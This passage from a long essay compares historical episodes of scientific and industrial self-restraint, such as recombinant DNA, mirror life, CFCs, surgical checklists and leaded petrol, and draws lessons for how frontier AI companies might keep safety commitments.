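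Laws have started to turn these documents into obligations. The European Union's code of practice for its AI Act requires companies that sign it to have a framework that meets set criteria. Under the California law that Anthropic supported in 2025, the state can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear.

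Fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones. A law can reduce this problem by specifying what the rules must at least cover, as the European code does, and by requiring companies to publish every change with its date and reason.

The size of the fine matters too. If Larch had promised to run the $60 million safety test from the example about resignations, it could skip the test, pay the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, and save $59 million. It would save less if customers, staff or insurers responded to the broken promise in ways that cost it money.

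## How biologists came to restrain risky research

A company that can save $59 million by breaking its own promise needs a reason other than money to keep it. Biologists have sometimes given up or delayed experiments in their own field, at first when no law or fine forced them to. They did so with research on recombinant DNA in 1974, bird flu in 2012 and mirror-image organisms in 2024. But in 2018 one scientist broke a similar norm by creating gene-edited babies.

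### The pause on recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other scientists had found an easier way to join DNA, and biologists at a conference that summer wrote to the National Academy of Sciences about the dangers of recombinant DNA. The Academy asked Berg for advice.

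In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and the rest of a small committee asked researchers to postpone the experiments the committee thought most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments that used animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The 11 signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the new method and could have done such experiments themselves.

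Many scientists protested, but every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The letter had no legal force. However, most of the laboratories depended on public grants, and the signatories had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, to write rules.

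In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. For riskier work, researchers would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The NIH turned this approach into rules in June 1976, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants.

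The full pause, which delayed the biologists' own research, had lasted only seven months. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979, as evidence grew that the weakened bacteria were harmless, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions. Local committees still routinely review the riskier experiments.

Biologists found restraint harder as soon as they had a product in sight. The NIH rules did not bind companies that took no public money, and Boyer co-founded one of the first, Genentech, in 1976. The next year, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. They later destroyed the material and started again. The breach was small, but the researchers knew the rules and depended on public funds.

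Critics of Asilomar object that the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents, a problem that biologists could claim to be best qualified to solve. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. In Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the historian Luis Campos says that nobody at the meeting discussed whom the technology would affect, and that the scientists did not start on guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability.

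A wider agenda might have produced no agreement in three and a half days, and Nobel laureates were already arguing on both sides. But in Campos's account, fear of lawsuits seems to have helped move the scientists, which weakens the popular story that they acted from conscience alone. AI companies can fear lawsuits too.

### Fourteen years of dispute over bird flu

The bird flu virus H5N1 has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both teams had NIH funding and wanted to find out whether the virus could evolve this ability in nature, so that health officials could watch for the warning signs.

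In this case, other scientists raised the alarm. In December 2011 a panel that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the studies without the details needed to repeat them. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments in a letter to the two journals. They defended the value and safety of the work, and said they wanted time to explain its benefits and let governments review their policies.

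During the pause, the advisory panel changed its mind about revised versions of the two papers, and the journals published them in May and June 2012. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their rules. They had given up about a year of follow-up work, though there is little sign that their beliefs had changed.

In 2014 American government laboratories had a series of accidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu, and rival groups of scientists published statements for and against the research. That October the White House imposed the next pause by stopping new federal funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH lifted the restriction in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review, under which the government later approved more work by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams.

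The argument over whether covid-19 came from a laboratory then made this research a political issue. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that makes a biological agent more harmful. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* turned the order into detailed rules. Scientists who break them can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

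Biologists still disagree about the US government's new policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. The virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and says it prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology argues that the definitions are too broad and will make it harder to prepare for outbreaks. It would rather see money spent on safer facilities and better training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The rules were due to take effect in mid-November 2026 and so far cover only federally supported research.

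The flu researchers' careers depended on the work, and they thought it saved lives. The two sides still disagreed after fourteen years of statements and reviews, and politicians settled the matter through the budget. A later government could reverse the decision in the same way.

### How the builders of mirror life changed their minds

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed molecules and DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror life would be an organism made from the opposite forms, and nobody can build one yet.

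Chemists at Purdue University warned in 1992 that a mirror-image organism would be immune to attack from normal life. Hardly anyone took up the warning. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes. The foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells that year, and Chinese and European funders supported related projects, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026).

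Nobody at the 2019 meeting specialised in immunology or infectious disease. Chemists didn't know how close biologists were to building a cell from scratch, and biologists didn't know how large chemists' mirror molecules had become. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose research on biological risks had funding from Open Philanthropy, put these facts together. In February 2022 he described the danger to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman could not find one, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he then asked.

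Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group of specialists tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. They included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. Glass joined the effort after a visit from Relman and later recalled feeling ill at the thought that 20 years of work on synthetic cells could help cause a catastrophe.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) appeared in *Science* in December 2024, together with a 299-page technical report. It argued that mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Its 38 authors could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of all species. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, but that research on mirror molecules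 for medicine continue.

The effect was quick. In 2025, two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar that February. Several funders, including the Sloan Foundation, announced they would not support work towards it. An ethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

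### Why the report was persuasive

Some of the authors were arguing against their own interests. Adamala had been paid to work towards mirror cells, and Glass had spent his career on the technology that would make them possible, so both had the knowledge to judge the danger and a reason to stay silent. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, an essay in The Scientist, the two described themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who do not call for bans lightly.

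The report's length mattered because it let specialists test the part they understood, which would have been harder with a short warning that mirror life could end the world. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone can build a mirror bacterium, and that it then survives outside the laboratory, evades immune systems, and spreads widely. A doubter who gives each of these four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the chance of all four at about 6%. If specialists persuade the doubter that each step is 80% likely, the total rises to 41%. But if an immunologist then shows that the bacterium has only a 10% chance of evading immune systems, the total falls to 5%.

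Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, did challenge that step. Hand first thought that a mirror image should not matter, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. On a closer look, Hand realised that the body has to detect an invader before it makes antibodies, and that the cells that detect it rely on receptors with a particular handedness. Hand became one of the authors.

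Biologists who accepted the argument could also carry on with almost any existing project. The authors did not object to the mirror molecules that chemists were already turning into drugs, and they judged that mirror bacteria would have few benefits that scientists could not get in other ways.

Nobody tested the report's influence in an experiment, and the list of authors doesn't show how many specialists heard the argument and remained unconvinced. The scientists who wrote it say that most of them were sceptical at first, which makes it better evidence than a letter from people who had always been worried. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for some of Esvelt's research and also helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that the scientists set up to continue the discussion. The same funder has supported work on AI risk, so a sceptic could suspect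 it of looking for catastrophes, though it could not have given Glass or Hand their expertise.

### Objections to limits on mirror research

The molecular biologist Zhu (2025), whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* that the danger is too distant to justify restrictions on basic research. Zhu's group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 building blocks, the longest so far. It has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, and is still years from succeeding. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components. Others doubt the danger itself, pointing out that some sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both normal and mirror forms and that immune systems can recognise both.

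The sharpest practical disagreement is over mirror ribosomes. Zhu wants to build them because they could speed up drug discovery. Adamala wants to stop before they are built, since a laboratory that had them would have a fairly direct route to a mirror cell. The biotechnologist Andrew Ellington told Ornes that mirror organisms were about "position 382" on a list of threats to humanity. Yet at a workshop in September 2025, Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). People can agree to a precaution against a danger they think is unlikely, as some signatories of the Pacing the Frontier petition did.

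Zhu would rather wait for a checkpoint, the first self-replicating cell assembled from ordinary biological parts, and tighten the rules then. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reject this approach because there may be few reliable warning signs, and because by the first success it may be too late for any defence. Within about a year of Zhu's article, researchers at the University of Minnesota had built a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The cell is not fully alive, so it is debatable whether it has reached Zhu's checkpoint. A checkpoint is of little use unless governments agree beforehand on what counts as reaching it and what they will do then.

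The restraint is recent and has required little sacrifice. Beliefs, public statements and some grants in the field have changed, but no one has yet had to give up a mirror organism that they knew how to build. Kalra and colleagues report that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all such work has stopped, unless those statements are old. No binding international ban exists, and most of the funding rules do not cover private money.

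### The gene-edited babies

One person can break a norm that nearly everyone else keeps. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whom he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year.

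He Jiankui had raised private money and used forged ethics documents, according to Chinese investigators. Several American scientists had heard about the plan. Some advised against it, but none made it public. The norm had been stated clearly, but a worried colleague had nobody to report a breach to.

He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019, and in December a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two of his colleagues. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Paul Berg was among 18 scientists and ethicists who called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on gene-edited babies.

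No one is known to have repeated the experiment since, so the norm survived and may be stronger. But the punishment came after the children were born. In gene editing, such a delay means harm to a few people at most. If someone released a mirror bacterium or a dangerous AI system that could copy itself, imprisoning them afterward would do little good.

### How AI differs

| Work | Who could do it | Commercial value at the time | Main source of money | Time until the benefit |
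|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A growing number of laboratories | Small | Public grants | Eight years to the first approved drug |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | A few specialised laboratories | Small | Public grants | Disputed |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Many laboratories and clinics | Potentially large | Private money was enough | Less than a year |
| Mirror organisms, 2024 | Nobody yet | None | Public grants and charities | At least a decade, if ever |
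| Frontier AI, 2026 | Around ten companies | Very large | Investors and customers | Already on sale |

AI seems to have only one advantage over biology here, which is that fewer people would have to agree. If each capable laboratory has a 5% chance of ignoring a norm, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one ignores it is 23% with five laboratories and 92% with 50. So it helps that there are few frontier developers. But the 5% figure suits scientists who have little to gain from ignoring the norm. If commercial pressure gave each of six developers a 50% chance of ignoring it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 98%.

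Public funders made a large difference in biology because the NIH could turn an informal agreement into a condition of nearly every grant. The biologists knew this when they met at Asilomar. Frontier AI developers have no such funder. Their closest equivalents are the investors and chip suppliers they can't do without, who profit from faster development.

The biologists also acted early. In 1974 and 2024 they gave up things they didn't yet have, whereas a frontier developer that stopped now would disappoint customers and shareholders. The flu researchers are a closer comparison because they already had results and careers to protect, and they agreed only to pause their work.

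These differences make scientists less likely to agree among themselves to halt AI development in general, but narrow limits on methods that nobody depends on yet are more feasible. For example, before OpenAI dismissed him, Mikita Balesni was working towards an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable by human monitors. Like the ban on mirror organisms, such a rule would forbid one dangerous step and allow related work to continue. It would be easiest to adopt before a company finds that unreadable reasoning makes its models better.

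A technical report could help here too. Engineers who had hoped to build models that reason in unreadable ways would need to help write it, as would specialists from outside AI who could question each step of the argument. The employees' petition of July 2026 had the right signatories but no detailed argument that a sceptical colleague could check.

### The warnings that people forget

Campaigners often cite Asilomar, partly because it worked, and the Future of Life Institute chose the same place for its 2017 meeting on AI principles. Failed attempts get less attention. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their findings on nuclear chain reactions secret from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed for about a year. The warning about mirror life also failed for more than 30 years, until a later version succeeded.

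A fairer test would begin with a list of every serious public warning scientists have made about their own field since 1945, regardless of what happened next. Researchers could then count how many led to restraint, and compare the fields where restraint lasted with those where it did not. Based only on the famous cases, the conditions in the table are no more than plausible explanations.

It is also hard to tell whether restraint prevented any harm. Recombinant DNA caused no known disaster during the pause or after the NIH relaxed its rules, which suggests that most of the experiments were safer than Berg's committee had feared. Rare dangers are harder to judge. If a line of research has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and restraint halves that chance, the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% without restraint and 95% with it. A decade without a disaster would therefore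 be almost no evidence about whether restraint helped.

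## How industries and professions adopted safety practices

It is easier to judge whether a safety measure worked when the harm is common enough to count, as with deaths after surgery, security flaws in software or lead in children's blood. The companies and professions facing these harms also had more to lose than most of the biologists did, because they already had products on sale or patients to treat when the warnings came.

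### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and plastic foam. Molina and Rowland argued that the gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reaction does not use it up.

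DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, pledged in 1975 to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). DuPont did not specify how much evidence would be enough, which left the company to decide. It also helped pay for research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results.

Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States ended most aerosol use in 1978. In the early 1980s, the evidence seemed to weaken. The National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

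In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that growing production of CFCs would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. Senior managers accepted the finding, and in September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000.

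DuPont still refused to stop making CFCs altogether. On 22 February 1988 three senators reminded the company of its pledge. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. In mid-March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that the ozone layer had thinned by 2.3% between 1969 and 1986. On 24 March DuPont said it would phase out the most damaging CFCs, but did not set a date. These products brought in $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

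The main rival explanation is that DuPont acted for profit. The most common CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont expected to sell substitutes at five to ten times the price, with fewer competitors. But customers would buy the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs. Suppose a $600 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs and the substitute costs ten times as much. A manufacturer that switches alone pays $18 more per refrigerator than its rivals. If a treaty makes everyone switch, all refrigerators cost about 3% more and no manufacturer loses sales to another. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont had already made its choice in 1986 and that the 1988 announcement only sped up the switch.

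The panel's report is the obvious explanation for why DuPont reversed its position when it did, between 4 and 24 March. The prospect of selling substitutes can't explain the timing, because that prospect was the same on both dates. The report probably both persuaded managers and showed them that stricter rules were coming. One executive also argued that DuPont should announce first and get the credit. The panel was unusually well placed to be trusted because McFarland, its only member from industry, could tell DuPont's managers whether the work was sound.

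The evidence therefore seems to have moved DuPont from accepting a 50% cut to accepting a full phase-out, while the treaty and the substitutes made the phase-out affordable. Profits from the phase-out were also uncertain. Electronics companies, the most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes.

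### Safer anaesthesia

In the 1970s a healthy patient could die in a minor operation because a breathing hose had come loose and nobody noticed. Such deaths were too rare for any one hospital to learn much from them. The engineer Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues instead asked 47 anaesthetists at one teaching hospital to describe mistakes and near misses. Their 1978 study, later reprinted as *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (Cooper, Newbower and colleagues, 2002), collected 359 preventable incidents. Human error played a part in 82% of them, and outright equipment failure accounted for only 14%. Loose breathing hoses, accidental changes in gas flow and mixed-up syringes were common.

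Anaesthetists also had a financial problem. In the early 1980s they made up 3% of the medical faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payments, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF). The hospitals insured themselves, so they bore these losses. *From the Literature* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) describes how questions from the insurer led a committee of Harvard anaesthetists to examine past claims. The committee concluded that closer monitoring of patients would have helped.

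The public had become worried too. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* lists a 1982 television documentary among the causes of change. According to the documentary's title, 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage. In 1985 anaesthetists set up the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF).

Harvard's anaesthetists then wrote minimum rules for monitoring patients and made them compulsory at all nine hospitals. The rules required an anaesthetist, for example, to stay in the room throughout and check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that the writers expected resistance but met none. The rules cost little to follow, came from colleagues, and addressed accidents that anaesthetists recognised. One of the writers took the rules to a committee of the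 American Society of Anesthesiologists before publication, and the society adopted national standards later in 1986.

Anaesthesia has become much safer, but estimates of the improvement vary widely. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a review that found deaths from anaesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000, a twentyfold improvement, but the review gives no test of statistical significance. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* reports that most recent studies find fewer than 1 death per 10,000, which it describes as two to three times better than in studies from the 1980s. Some of the disagreement probably comes from definitions, since researchers may count only deaths caused by anaesthesia alone or also include those it contributed to.

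Nobody can say how much of the improvement the standards caused. Pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and show how much oxygen the blood carries, spread through operating rooms in the same years. Drugs and training also improved.

The evidence that practice changed is stronger. The trusted sources were colleagues, as in the trials of opinion leaders, but hospitals also stood to save money and could make the rules compulsory.

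### The surgical checklist

Operating teams that use the World Health Organization's surgical checklist pause to speak at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is and which operation they need, check that the patient has had antibiotics, and count the sponges. Saying these things aloud makes them common knowledge in the room, so a nurse who notices a mistake has an obvious moment to mention it.

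A 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after the hospitals introduced the checklist. *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation*, a study from Madagascar, reports that patients in poorer hospitals gained the most. The checklist costs almost nothing, and hospitals and governments adopted it quickly.

A 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had told hospitals to adopt the surgical safety checklist, found no significant fall in deaths or complications. However, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* reports that patients at a Chilean hospital had almost 30% lower odds of dying after it adopted the checklist. In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell by 36.6%, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The Scottish death rate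 had hardly been falling before the checklist, and patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other measures may have contributed to the fall.

One explanation for the Ontario result is that hospitals filled in the checklist without having the conversation it was meant to prompt. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 29 nurses, 13 surgeons and 9 anaesthetists, who described teams that went through the checklist inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it wasn't. A hospital's records can therefore show full compliance even if a nurse ticked every box after the surgeon had started operating.

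Suppose that 1% of patients die after surgery and that a proper checklist prevents 40% of those deaths. A hospital system reports that its teams use the checklist in 98% of operations, but they use it properly in only 25%. The death rate then falls from 1% to 0.9%. Researchers would need records of almost 150,000 operations before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could easily conclude that a useful checklist doesn't work.

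The original study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It compared each hospital with its own past, so any other improvement in those months would have been credited to the checklist. The hospitals had also agreed to take part, and teams may work more carefully when researchers are watching. And a checklist can't do much for a hospital whose teams already take every precaution on it. The Ontario result probably reflects both poor use of the checklist and a smaller true effect, but the published death rates don't show how much each contributed.

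A programme in South Carolina tried to deal with poor use directly. Hospitals joined voluntarily, formed leadership teams of clinicians and executives, and worked through 12 steps designed to change how surgical teams behave, according to the *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*.

An AI company's safety test can become a formality in the same way. Suppose Larch, the imaginary AI company, requires a signed form before every release. A manager who only counts forms will report full compliance even if engineers sign without reading the test results. An auditor would learn more by sitting in on a few release meetings.

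### Microsoft after the worms

In 2001 two self-spreading programs, Code Red and Nimda, infected large numbers of computers that ran Microsoft's web server. That September the research firm Gartner advised businesses to switch to other web servers because it no longer trusted Microsoft to fix its server, The Register (2001) reported. Most customers ignored the advice. Microsoft's server lost some market share from July to September but recovered to 30.75% by the end of the year, according to Baseline.

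In December 2001 Michael Howard, one of Microsoft's own engineers, spent two hours explaining security flaws to the company's chairman, Bill Gates, and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had co-written. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read the book and loved it, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022).

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees in a memo that security now took priority over new features. The Register printed the whole memo in *MS' highest priority must be security* and wondered if it was a "PR smokescreen". Doubt was reasonable because this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. But the analyst Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought it was more likely to succeed than the earlier two, partly because it came from Microsoft's most senior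 executive.

In the memo, Gates was open about the commercial motive. He wanted businesses to run more of their work on Microsoft's internet services, and he warned that they would not do so unless they trusted its software. Large customers were also complaining. *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (Acohido, 2002) reports that John Gilligan, who controlled a $6 billion technology budget at the US Air Force, told Microsoft's executives that the Air Force would give its business to whoever offered better security.

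More than 8,500 Microsoft engineers then stopped their normal work to search Windows for flaws. *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reports that the search took nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost over $100 million. That was less than half a percent of Microsoft's revenue for the year, and few customers could have replaced Windows within two months. A frontier developer that stopped its normal work for as long would risk much more, because its customers can switch to a rival's model far more easily.

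*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how the company turned this one-off effort into a routine. Engineers had to take security training every year. Before writing a program, they listed what an attacker might want from it and how the attacker could get in. They then checked the code with automated tools and by hand. A central security team reviewed the product before release, so the people facing a deadline did not judge their own work.

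Microsoft measured the results by counting security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it fixes flaws.

| Product | Period compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server (2000 and 2003 versions) | First 320 days on sale, serious flaws only | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, a database | 15 months before and after a security update | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, an email server | 21 months before and after a security update | 7 | 1 |

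These are Microsoft's own figures, and critics pointed out that the company had changed its severity ratings between the two versions of Windows. In *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), Microsoft replied that it had re-rated the older bulletins under the new system. eWeek reported a later count of 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, which is a smaller but still large improvement.

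The database and email comparisons are weaker because flaws get harder to find as a product ages. If outsiders find half of a database's remaining flaws every 15 months, bulletins would fall from 13 to about 6 or 7 even if engineering hadn't improved, which would explain more than half of the fall to 3. The Windows comparison avoids this problem by counting from each version's release, although hackers may not have tried equally hard to break into both versions. In 2005 Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but said it was too early for firm claims.

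Microsoft did not keep up the new habits everywhere in the company. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a secret Microsoft key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) quoted Gates's memo and found that Microsoft had drifted away from it. The company had meant to retire the key in 2021, but it stopped replacing such keys by hand after a large outage that year and had not finished the automatic system that was supposed to take over. The US State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did, using a detailed activity log that Microsoft offered only to customers who paid extra.

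### Leaded petrol and the wrong trusted source

In the 1920s General Motors began to promote tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops engines from knocking. In 1924 several workers who made it died and others were severely poisoned. The manufacturers took leaded petrol off the market and the US Surgeon General appointed a panel of scientists to study it, according to the Multinational Monitor (1990). The panel found no good reason for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926.

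*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, correctly warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

For the next four decades, most of what officials and doctors knew about lead in petrol came from scientists paid by the lead industry. The best known was Robert Kehoe, who ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and was medical director of the company that sold the additive. He argued that people had always had some lead in their bodies and that small amounts did no harm. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson drafted the first federal health rule on leaded petrol. Their paper, *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson,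 2009), explains that the industry was the main funder of research on lead and health and could restrict what its scientists published. As a result, the great majority of studies before the early 1970s favoured the industry.

It was reasonable for officials to believe the experts, who had good credentials and knew more about lead than anyone else, and whose papers agreed with one another. But readers could not tell how many studies the industry had discouraged or kept from publication. An AI developer creates the same problem if it publishes only its favourable safety reviews.

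Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth when he found that modern lead contaminated nearly everything in the laboratory. He later showed that industry, and leaded petrol in particular, had greatly increased the amount of lead in the environment and in people. This undermined Kehoe's argument, because an amount of lead that was typical in the 1960s could still be far above the natural level.

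It also exposed a flaw in the evidence that lead was safe. Researchers look for harm by comparing people who have been exposed with people who haven't, but Bridbord and Hanson point out that virtually all American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, which doctors later treated as the level of concern. Scientists could not clearly see the effects of such small amounts until lead levels had started to fall.

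Even then, better evidence was not enough by itself. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which Congress had given new powers over air pollution, thought Patterson was probably right but chose not to base its rule on his studies. The studies did not show how much harm a given amount of lead in petrol would do, and the industry had spent years attacking them. If a court rejected them, it might strike down the rule too. The agency relied instead on a wide range of newer research, much of it about children who swallowed lead in dirt and dust near busy roads.

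The industry used more than scientific arguments to fight the EPA's rule. A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job. The National Academy of Sciences produced a report on airborne lead, but several of its contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries, so the EPA did not rely on it. Other government departments opposed the rule, partly because many health experts thought old paint was the real danger and feared that attention to petrol would distract from it. An environmental group got a court to order a decision within 30 days, and the EPA issued the rule in December 1973. A court struck it down in January 1975, but the full appeals court restored it in March 1976.

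The strongest rival explanation for the end of leaded petrol is the catalytic converter. Carmakers were about to fit converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins them, so new cars needed unleaded petrol whatever anyone believed about health. The health rule mainly sped up the change by also covering petrol for older cars. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed, but removing the lead clearly improved health. The share of American children aged 1 to 5 with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and about 2000. Reducing lead in food and paint helped too, but the fall in blood lead closely matched the fall in petrol lead.

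Industry opponents had said that the rule could threaten as many as 50 refineries. Only one small, old refinery closed, and the rule may not have been the cause. The arguments continued outside the United States. In New Zealand in the 1980s, the British company that made the additive was still building friendly relations with energy officials, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*.

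The history of leaded petrol shows that a group can trust the wrong source for decades. In the dispute over AI, people who fear the technology can cite this history because companies control most of the evidence about their own models, and sceptics can cite it because a few donors with strong views about catastrophe fund much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. In either case, it helps to ask who paid for the work, whether the funder could have stopped publication, and whether anyone with a different funder has found the same thing.

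### The five cases compared

| Case | Trusted source | Incentive to change | Outside force | Delay | Level of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A scientific panel that included a DuPont employee | Dearer substitutes to sell | Montreal Protocol and the threat of stricter US rules | 14 years from first paper to phase-out decision | Costly restraint |
| Anaesthesia | Colleagues' studies of incidents and claims | Lower malpractice costs | Insurer and bad publicity | 8 years from Cooper's study to published standards | Routine practice |
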